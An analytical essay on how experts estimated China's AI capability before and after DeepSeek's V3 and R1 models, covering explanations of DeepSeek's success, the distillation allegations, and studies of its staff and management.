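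The argument that regulation would hold China back has held up worst. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China largely caught up during the same four years in which it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules. This supports the policy that Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted, though for a different reason. They thought the United States could safely regulate AI because China was so far behind, while the Carnegie Endowment concludes from China's progress that regulation need not make a country fall behind.

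The article's evidence about organizations was sound but came mostly from the academy, Baidu and Huawei. Those were reasonable choices in June 2023, when DeepSeek was about a month old. But a country's position at the frontier depends on its best laboratory, and the failings of three famous ones could not show what a new one would do. The article also cited the Cold War, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. It could equally have cited forecasts that underestimated the Soviet Union by predicting its first atomic bomb too late.

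Ding took a different approach in his Senate testimony that September, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). He distinguished a country's ability to innovate from its diffusion capacity, or its ability to spread new technology through its economy. He argued that, judged by diffusion, China was far from being a science and technology superpower. An essay in China Leadership Monitor uses the same distinction to criticize a report by Schmidt and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, which emphasized China's growing strength in research.

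This estimate had little to do with chips. DeepSeek's success could not refute it, because a laboratory can build an excellent model in a country where few factories or hospitals know how to use one. It was still unclear in 2026 whether the estimate was right, though open-weight models make it easier for AI use to spread.

Some people doubted the ambitions of Chinese companies. In October 2023 a guest told the newsletter ChinaTalk that China's AI industry was progressing slowly because complying with regulations took so much effort and many entrepreneurs didn't seem eager to build globally dominant models. A year later, in a comment on a ChinaTalk article about DeepSeek, the same person admitted to having expected China to lag for longer. They wrote that the rules had since become clearer, but that the culture had also changed, and companies like DeepSeek now wanted people who cared more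 about hard problems than about money.

Schmidt put more weight on hardware. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg that the United States was probably two or three years ahead, which in his world was "an eternity". He added that China was struggling with a shortage of semiconductors but was ready to win if it could get the hardware (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). The hardware gap was real and has lasted. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. But it was wrong to infer a delay of two or three years from that gap.

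### Being behind and staying behind

In October 2023, Schmidt said that China was a couple of years behind in AI because it lacked the best chips and enough training text in Chinese, but also that it was "going to win" (Harvard Gazette, 2023). These claims are compatible, because a country's current lag doesn't determine whether it will eventually overtake its rival. DeepSeek's releases are much more relevant to his claim about the lag than to his prediction that China would win.

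An analyst can measure China's lag as the age of the American models that its best models now equal, or as the time it will need to equal today's best American model. If Chinese laboratories are speeding up, the second number will be smaller than the first. Toner, Xiao and Ding were describing the situation in June 2023, so their estimate of two or three years may have been about right for that date.

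As a forecast, that estimate would have been too long. In May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek's V2 was not far off GPT-4's performance. By December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o, a better model. A Chinese laboratory therefore needed between 14 and 21 months to match GPT-4. Schmidt's estimate of May 2024 is harder to defend, because on the day he gave it V2 was already close to GPT-4, which was little more than a year old.

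R1 narrowed the gap further. It roughly equaled o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced only four months earlier. But by then OpenAI had also shown results from o3, which Patel and colleagues considered significantly more capable than either. R1 therefore ruled out a two-year lag in reasoning models but not a lag of several months, and a laboratory can repeatedly surprise the world while trailing a rival by half a year.

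DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the gap in much the same way in a July 2024 interview. He said that people often put China one or two years behind, but that the important difference was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker. They needed twice as much again, he said, because they learned less from the same data, which makes about four times as much in total. If methods improve fourfold each year, the rate that Patel and colleagues cite, this is a gap of about one year.

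DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been. He also said that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and didn't know how to organize talented people to do it. In 2026, ChinaTalk still described DeepSeek as working within the limits of the hardware it could get.

### The people who noticed DeepSeek in 2024

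DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024. The next day, Schmidt told Bloomberg that China was two or three years behind, while Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, published by SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies were now competitive.

Analysts looked at the design, test results, price and training compute of DeepSeek's V2. They found inventions in the design, including the compressed memory that V3 later used, and concluded that DeepSeek had not copied Western firms. V2 did better than Llama 3 70B with a fifth of that model's training compute, and came fairly close to GPT-4 with a twentieth of GPT-4's.

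DeepSeek might have been subsidizing its low price, so analysts checked whether it could make money at that price. DeepSeek said a server with eight H800 chips could produce more than 50,000 tokens a second. At its listed price, that would bring in about $50 an hour, while such a server cost about $15 an hour to run in China. Actual revenue would be lower because no server is always busy, but the margin left plenty of room for profit.

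Most of this information was public. Analysts could also use it to estimate DeepSeek's algorithmic efficiency, which chip counts don't measure. Eight months before R1, they had evidence against the assumption that Chinese laboratories were less efficient than American ones.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, took the same paper as evidence about DeepSeek's staff. In *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024), his newsletter of 13 May, he noted that DeepSeek had written its own low-level software for Nvidia chips, which is notoriously difficult. He inferred that its team deeply understood the infrastructure needed to train ambitious models. He thought China had many such teams despite the export controls. The test scores alone would have been weaker evidence, since V2 beat Llama 3 70B on a hard math test by only 43.6 percent to 42.2 percent.

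In November ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called DeepSeek the Chinese AI laboratory to watch and translated Liang's July interview, which covers hiring and management at length. By then the company had released a preview of R1 that beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. ChinaTalk published two more articles about DeepSeek before the full version of R1 came out, the second on 12 January.

ChinaTalk also considered hardware. It argued that DeepSeek could keep building larger models because it probably had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, a guess it took from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. It called this orders of magnitude more computing power than the 10,000 A100s the company admitted to having. That was an exaggeration, because even 50,000 H100s would have had only about 16 times the computing power of those A100s, and the mixture of chips that SemiAnalysis later described would have had about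 eight times. If the later evidence for a much smaller fleet is right, ChinaTalk judged the laboratory correctly but relied partly on an inaccurate chip count.

Few others were paying attention to DeepSeek. Eleven days after V2's release, *Fortune* named Ernie Bot as China's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT and listed four Chinese startups worth between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion, none of which was DeepSeek. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so no investors had valued it, and a list based on valuations would have missed it. SemiAnalysis had also focused on other companies at first. In an article on GPT-4, quoted on Hatena Bookmark, it predicted that Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others would soon match that model because OpenAI's work was replicable. The prediction was good, but none of the companies it named caused the surprise.

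### How many of the estimates rested on chips

| Date | Source | Judgment | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt | China possibly level by 2022 | national plan, talent | too early |
| Mar 2019 | Cady and Etzioni | China leads in the most-cited tenth of papers by 2020 | publication trends | correct, but only about papers |
| Mar 2021 | NSCAI | a peer in many areas, could lead within ten years | plans, resources, talent | open until 2031 |
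| Mid-2021 | *Forbes* | Wu Dao 2.0 a major advance | parameter count | misleading |
| Jun 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | years behind | imitation, weak products, chips, censorship, regulation, economy | a gap of months by Jan 2025 |
| Sep 2023 | Ding | far from a technology superpower | slow diffusion | not tested by new models |
| Oct 2023 | Schmidt | a couple of years behind, but will win | data, chips | lag soon out of date, winner undecided |
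| 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI researchers | far behind | dependence on foreign models | a gap of months by Jan 2025 |
| 7 May 2024 | Schmidt | two or three years behind | chips | probably wrong already |
| 7 May 2024 | Patel and Nishball | Chinese companies competitive | design, tests, price, compute | correct |
| 13 May 2024 | Clark | DeepSeek's team highly skilled | engineering details | correct |
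| 27 Nov 2024 | ChinaTalk | DeepSeek the laboratory to watch | design, hiring, management, chips | correct |

Five of these twelve judgments rated China's AI capacity low after the export controls. Only Schmidt's May 2024 judgment rested mainly on chips. His earlier one and the article by Toner, Xiao and Ding combined chips with other grounds, and the remaining two did not rely on chips. Neglect of organizations does not explain most of the low estimates either, since Toner, Xiao and Ding discussed in some detail how Chinese laboratories worked.

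These twelve judgments were chosen by hand, and three are Schmidt's, so they cannot show how common each kind of reasoning was. All twelve are public, and classified assessments may have relied much more heavily on evidence about chips. Correct judgments are also easier to find than mistaken ones, because people remember who praised DeepSeek in 2024 and forget who praised laboratories that then disappointed.

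Many of the judgments also supported a policy goal. The commission wanted more spending, a demand Axios reported under the headline *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted regulation. American politicians often invoke Chinese prowess to win votes or pass bills, according to ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess*. Such goals give people a reason to prefer some evidence over the rest, though they don't make an estimate wrong.

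Eric Schmidt's remarks in late 2024 are one sign that reliance on chips was more common than the published judgments suggest. At Harvard on 18 November, two months before R1, he said the United States was falling behind China. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him saying that he and other experts had known software would leak but had expected limits on hardware to hold China back, which they did for some time. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, an excerpt from a Bloomberg interview about his new book, he admits he was wrong to put the gap at two to two and a half years. The models that changed his mind included Alibaba's Qwen, and he doesn't mention DeepSeek in the excerpt. In December he still called China's progress over the previous six months remarkable, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

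Schmidt's new estimate was too high, since OpenAI was still ahead when R1 appeared. In explaining it at Harvard, he credited China's engineers, electricity supply and subsidies, but he also thought the chip restrictions had failed because Chinese firms had built powerful chips of their own and assembled enough of them. DeepSeek had in fact trained V2 on Nvidia's H800s and was about to release V3, which was also trained on them. Schmidt had raised his estimate of China's hardware without asking whether its laboratories were getting more out of each chip.

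## How DeepSeek's success was explained in January 2025

Schmidt had explained China's progress by supposing it had more hardware than he had thought. When DeepSeek became famous two months later, some Americans explained its success the same way. Many investors instead concluded that a leading model no longer took much hardware, and sold their Nvidia shares. Other explanations put less weight on chips, and most of them have held up better.

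### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, with a technical report that gave the number of chips in the training cluster and a training cost of $5.576 million. The company's free chatbot, based on V3, followed on 10 January, according to The Week (2025). R1 came out on 20 January, and two days later *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described how the company had trained it. By 27 January, the chatbot was the top free app on American iPhones, ahead of ChatGPT.

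Nvidia's shares fell just under 17 percent that day. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) puts the loss at $589 billion. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data center businesses rely on Nvidia chips, each fell at least 8.7 percent, NBC DFW reported. The selling was concentrated in the companies that depended most on demand for AI hardware. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 3.1 percent and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent, but most American stocks rose, according to PBS's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* (2025).

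The *Washington Post*, as quoted in The Week, attributed the turmoil on Wall Street to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its model on about 2,000 H800s. In Morningstar's *AI stock rout*, analyst Dan Romanoff says DeepSeek's low training costs made investors wonder whether large American technology companies needed to spend so many billions on AI.

DeepSeek had published the chip count and cost for V3 a month earlier. Only R1 and the chatbot's popularity were new. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the days after the crash, he wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice in December. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden.

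### Six explanations

Few commentators stated a prediction outright, so the last column of this table gives what each explanation implied.

| Explanation | Who held it in January 2025 | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had hidden chips | Alexandr Wang; Patel and colleagues in part | later disclosures would reveal much more computing power |
| A leading model takes few chips | many investors | demand for AI chips would fall |
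| Costs were falling everywhere | Amodei; Patel and colleagues | American companies would soon match V3's cost, and would still spend more |
| Reasoning models were briefly cheap to replicate | Amodei; Patel and colleagues | several laboratories would build one, and then the leaders would pull ahead |
| DeepSeek copied American models | researchers at OpenAI; Patel and colleagues in part | DeepSeek would depend on access to each new American model |
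| DeepSeek's team was unusually good | Patel and colleagues; Amodei | DeepSeek would keep inventing methods that others adopted |

Patel and colleagues appear in five of the six rows, so the rows do not represent six separate camps. Commentators mostly disagreed about how much weight each explanation deserved.

### Hidden chips or few chips

People who suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips and people who believed few chips were enough contradicted each other, but both groups measured capacity by hardware. Those who suspected hidden chips reasoned that a model as good as R1 must have taken a lot of hardware. Investors who sold Nvidia accepted DeepSeek's chip count and reasoned that everyone else could now manage with as few.

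Those who suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips raised the chip count in an input-based estimate but kept the assumed yield per chip. Investors raised the yield for every laboratory, treating the gain as a property of the technology. Neither explanation allows for a laboratory that gets more out of its chips than its competitors do.

The case for hidden chips has since weakened. In September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had taken 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 itself took. Patel and colleagues had written that generating synthetic training data for R1 required a significant amount of computing power, but DeepSeek puts that step at 5,000 chip-hours. These are the company's own figures. It may well have owned many more chips than it mentioned, including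 some smuggled ones, and could have used them for experiments. Still, hidden chips aren't needed to explain how it trained V3 or R1.

Amodei used a high chip count for a different purpose. He wanted to show that DeepSeek's success did not discredit export controls, which he had long supported. Taking the reported 50,000 Hopper chips as roughly right, he guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many, so DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than they were. (He had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and corrected this in a footnote.)

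That comparison treats weaker chips as equal to stronger ones. The mix of chips reported by SemiAnalysis is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, so if the American companies mostly had H100s, their advantage was four- to sixfold. If the leaked minutes of 2026 are right and DeepSeek still had fewer than 10,000 "H-series" equivalents a year later, the advantage was more than tenfold. Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its competitors is therefore doubtful.

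Investors were right that DeepSeek had needed few chips to match an existing model, but wrong to expect demand for chips to fall. Within days of the crash, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models were pushing up prices for H100s and H200s. Economists call a version of this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource when it becomes more productive because it is worth using for more things. DeepSeek's fundraising and data center plans in 2026 also suggest rising demand for chips.

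*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, made a more careful argument from scarcity. It said the controls might be speeding up China's progress because Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. The engineering record partly supports both views. DeepSeek limited traffic between machines as a direct response to the H800's weakened connections. But its compressed memory and its way of balancing work between experts would save money on any chip, so a laboratory with unlimited H100s would also have had reason to develop them.

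### Was V3 on the ordinary trend?

Amodei calls individual gains in training efficiency compute multipliers. Most are small, perhaps 1.2-fold, and a few are very large. He guessed that together they were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year, and he argued that DeepSeek-V3 was simply a continuation of that trend.

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. On the usual trend, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. Amodei also thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Together, the two factors imply that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more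 than that.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 3.4 times less than Sonnet, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million, which it probably did. Amodei preferred the higher rate because he thought progress had sped up since 2020, and because the old estimate left out gains from better hardware and from running it more efficiently. His rate also matches the one Patel and colleagues cite.

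The factor of two is harder to check because it is one company's judgment of a competitor's model, made in an essay defending a policy. But Amodei's conclusion that V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older is close to Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind. The trend argument seems broadly right about V3's cost.

The trend of falling training costs explains DeepSeek's low cost better than it explains why DeepSeek was the company to achieve it. A laboratory doesn't get cheaper training just by waiting. Meta, for example, got much less out of its computing power with Llama 3 70B than DeepSeek did. Someone who knew the trend in mid-2024 could have predicted that some company would match GPT-4o for a few million dollars around the end of the year, but would have had no reason to expect that company to be in Hangzhou. Amodei acknowledged this, calling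 it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. He also called DeepSeek's staff "very talented engineers".

### Why R1 followed o1 so quickly

DeepSeek matched o1 only four months after OpenAI announced it, which V3's position on a cost curve does not explain. Amodei said this was possible because reasoning models were at a "crossover point". Companies had been scaling up pretraining for years, so further gains there were expensive. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and all of them were still spending little on it. At that stage, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford it. Patel and colleagues gave much the same explanation.

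The disclosed cost of R1, $294,000 on top of V3, and the number of competitors both fit this well. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues note that it was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks Google reported, though three is a small selection.

DeepSeek's paper also shows how much depended on the pretrained model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but the models got no better at a difficult math exam. The method began to work only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step and using a tree search like the one in Google's AlphaGo, but gave up on both. R1 was therefore cheap for a laboratory that already had V3 and had paid for the failed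 experiments.

Amodei wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1 and was much less interesting than V3 as engineering. A LessWrong commenter, replying under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the experimental version that learned to reason without any worked examples. The objection is partly fair, because OpenAI had not published its method and DeepSeek had to find one that worked, even if American laboratories already knew it.

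Both Amodei and Patel and colleagues expected the easy period to end soon, with leaders spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this kind of training and followers taking longer to catch up. That does not seem to have happened. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November 2026, quotes an American official and two people familiar with Chinese developers. None of them disputes that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though they disagree about why. The forecast assumed that followers would have to pay for the expensive training themselves, but distillation can spare them some of that cost.

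### How much DeepSeek copied

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought some of the data seemed to come from those models. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is a standard technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models.

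DeepSeek told the referees during peer review of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

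The supplement also describes an experiment meant to rule out copying from o1. The researchers took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small math model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students. The supplement reports these scores, among others:

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 problems solved |
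|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | no reasoning training | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | no reasoning training | 9.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | examples written by R1 | 72.6% |
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| o1 | OpenAI's unpublished method | 79.2% |
| R1 | examples and reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

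The small model nearly tripled its score, and it could not have seen o1's answers. But it solved only 22 percent of the problems, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning, not that R1 learned everything that way. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. Based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1, he thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without those examples.

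R1-Zero's score supports the same conclusion. The model was trained without worked examples and still solved 77.9 percent of the problems, nearly as many as the finished R1. The later training, which did use examples, made much more difference on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions in which another model picks the better of two answers. R1-Zero won 24.7 percent of those comparisons and R1 won 87.6 percent. If DeepSeek used borrowed answers, they probably did more for R1's usefulness as an assistant than for its mathematics.

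The American government took a much harsher view in September 2026. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through gray-market resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 and had used the results to train V3 and R1.

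The details the agencies give support a weaker claim about January 2025. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly came out before R1. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period when the agencies say the distillation took place. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the later models may have contributed to the updates. The list does not include o1, the model R1 most resembled. GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the AIME problems, so training on its outputs could hardly have enabled R1 to solve 80 percent. The skills the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are mostly assistant skills, such as legal work, answering questions and creative writing. The agencies mention mathematics in Moonshot's case but not in DeepSeek's.

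A few billion tokens could still matter a great deal in later training, though they would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples used in R1's later training held only about 6.4 billion tokens, so a campaign of the size the agencies describe could have supplied a large part of such a set.

The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Even at o1's price of $60 per million tokens, buying 6.4 billion tokens would have added only about $384,000. American companies had spent much more developing models that could write such answers, and DeepSeek would not have paid that cost at any price per token.

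The Reuters investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, since the American government was pressing Beijing on the issue and people close to the developers have reason to credit their work. For V3 and R1, at least, the published evidence fits the second account better.

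### Capability produced elsewhere

Distillation makes it hard to judge a laboratory by its results, whether one credits its chips or its people. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models show how large the problem can be. DeepSeek started from closely comparable models and trained one with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, which took a lot of computing power. That model solved 47 percent of the AIME problems. DeepSeek trained the other on R1's 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times, and it solved 72.6 percent. By the usual formula, this second training run took about a thousandth of V3's pretraining compute.

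Suppose an unknown laboratory had released the distilled model without explaining how it was made. An analyst who counted chips would suspect a hidden cluster or credit the laboratory with extremely efficient methods, while one who judged organizations would conclude that it had brilliant researchers. Both would be wrong, because DeepSeek had done most of the computing and research. Similarly, any skill that DeepSeek took from GPT-4o makes DeepSeek's chips look more productive and its staff more inventive than they were.

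Skills gained through distillation are also a poor guide to what a laboratory will do next. The distilled Qwen model did not reach R1's level. DeepSeek's researchers called distillation economical and effective, but concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. AsiaOne reported that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who in 2024 used about 5,000 of o1's answers to improve an Alibaba model, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If American companies found a way to block distillation, a laboratory that depended on it might fall behind quickly, while one that used it only to save time would lose some speed.

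Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also borrow from Chinese labs, building products on their open models. An estimate of American capacity based on those products would have the same flaw.

### Which explanations can be true together

These explanations can all be true, and much of the disagreement disappears once each is matched to the fact it explains best. Falling costs explain why somebody could train a model like V3 so cheaply at the end of 2024. A good team explains why DeepSeek was the company that did it. The low cost of early reasoning training explains why R1 followed so soon once V3 existed. Distillation may have improved both models' answers to ordinary requests, and DeepSeek may have used additional chips to run the experiments behind the two models.

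The stronger versions of the distillation and talent explanations do conflict. If distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work, its researchers cannot deserve most of the credit for R1. But other laboratories adopted their methods, as the talent explanation predicted, and this could not have happened if DeepSeek had only copied others. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms.

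DeepSeek has not released its training data, however. Outsiders can test the published models and repeat the published methods, but they cannot check how many of the training examples came from someone else's model.

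## Staff, management and research culture at DeepSeek

DeepSeek kept its training data private but published the names of the people who worked on its models. Zegart and Johnston used the names to trace about 200 careers. Their study supports the view that China can train excellent AI researchers at home, but it contains little about how DeepSeek managed its staff. Most of what outsiders know about its management comes from the founder, Liang Wenfeng.

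### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston took the author lists of five papers on DeepSeek's first language model, V2, a coding version of V2, V3 and R1. In February 2025 they looked up each name in OpenAlex, an online catalog that links research publications to their authors' institutions. They put each person's institutions in date order to see who had moved between countries.

The study counted 223 authors. Eleven had no OpenAlex profile and another ten had profiles that named no institution, which should leave 202 with a known institution. The study gives 201, probably because the correct total is 222, as in its own breakdown by number of papers. The ten whose profiles named no institution had published about four papers each on average, so they were probably junior.

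Of the 201 people, 55 percent (111) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 24 percent (49) had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Many had trained in the state's research system, although DeepSeek itself grew with private funding. The largest group, 53 people, had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes.

Thirty-one people are credited on all five DeepSeek papers. Zegart and Johnston call them the Key Team and cite their record to dispute press reports that DeepSeek's staff were untested. The median Key Team member had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, a report on that model's safety. But this compares DeepSeek's core staff with OpenAI's full list, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249. OpenAI's average was about four times DeepSeek's because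 a few of its authors were very highly cited. DeepSeek seems to have relied less on star researchers, but its staff as a whole were not clearly more experienced than OpenAI's.

DeepSeek's author lists also include people who did no research. The V3 paper has 197 authors, 47 of whom worked only in data annotation, business or compliance.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

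| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55 percent) | 145 (54 percent) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24 percent) | 80 (30 percent) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

In the update, 70 percent of the authors with international careers had ended up back in China. Thirteen authors had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had also returned.

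### Limits of the records

OpenAlex assigns publications to individual researchers, which is hard when many share a name. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and ORCID, an organization that issues identity numbers to researchers. In a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast, Zegart took the medical and bioengineering backgrounds as a sign that DeepSeek mixes fields as a university does. Some of these links may be real, but many are more likely cases of mistaken identity. The study counts Liang among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but the profile published with his July 2024 interview describes his background as entirely local.

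A false match can credit an author with someone else's foreign career or publications, but it can't remove a real foreign career. The study therefore probably understates how many authors never left China and overstates how often other researchers had cited them.

Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. But all 31 Key Team members worked on V2, and Zegart and Johnston found foreign institutions in the records of 14 of the 28 for whom they had data. False matches may explain part of the difference, and Liang may not have counted someone who spent a year abroad as a student.

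The update shows how unstable these records are. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also have appeared on the first five, so the 31 people in the update are the same 31 as before. Yet the number recorded as having purely Chinese careers fell from 14 in 2025 to ten in 2026. For the drop to be real, at least four people would have had to acquire a foreign affiliation within about a year. It seems more likely that OpenAlex changed some of its entries.

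The 31 names on every paper do not show that all 31 people still work at DeepSeek, since the papers record only who contributed to the work. *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026), an article in the Chinese venture capital outlet 投资界, names four researchers who took jobs elsewhere between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, Ruan Chong to a self-driving company and Guo Daya to ByteDance. All four are on the Key Team list.

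Researchers also tend to gain citations after they succeed. Zegart and Johnston collected their citation data after DeepSeek had published V2 and V3, and the update attributes the later rise partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's work. The high counts of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that an analyst could have spotted these people in 2023. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the update gives the Key Team's median citation count as about 700 in 2025 and 1,200 in 2026, but the original study put the 2025 figure at 501.

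### Management as Liang describes it

Liang has described his company at length three times, in interviews with 暗涌Waves in May 2023 and July 2024 and in a meeting with investors whose minutes leaked in 2026. In 2024 he had reason to make DeepSeek attractive to recruits, and in 2026 he was raising money. No outsider has audited his claims, so they are best read as self-description.

In the 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, Liang said the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and others a few years out of school. He said he hired for passion and curiosity. DeepSeek generally gave people no fixed roles and let them divide the work among themselves. Anyone with an idea could recruit interested colleagues and use the training cluster without approval. He called this bottom-up, but added that management assigned resources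 once an idea looked promising.

According to the 2026 minutes, as reported by ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that company tasks should take up no more than half of a researcher's time. Researchers could spend the other half on their own projects if computing power was available. They rarely worked overtime, because he thought good ideas came from idle curiosity, which constant pressure left no room for. Fortune (2026) reports that he also claimed to run the company without performance targets. To protect researchers' time, he turned down work, and DeepSeek deliberately left many of its products unimproved. In 2025, it considered closing its consumer products altogether.

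Accounts from staff are few and mostly second-hand. Liang's interviewer had heard from employees that the office's central meeting rooms had doors on both sides, so that anyone could wander into a discussion. Some DeepSeek researchers said that Liang understood technical details better than the people working on them. 投资界 describes a research team with roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else. This structure is flat but very centralized, since Liang owns most of the company and can fund or stop any project.

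Other reports indicate that DeepSeek paid very well, which qualifies Liang's picture of people who put research before money. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year, well above its large Chinese competitors. But Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that DeepSeek's pay was comparable to ByteDance's.

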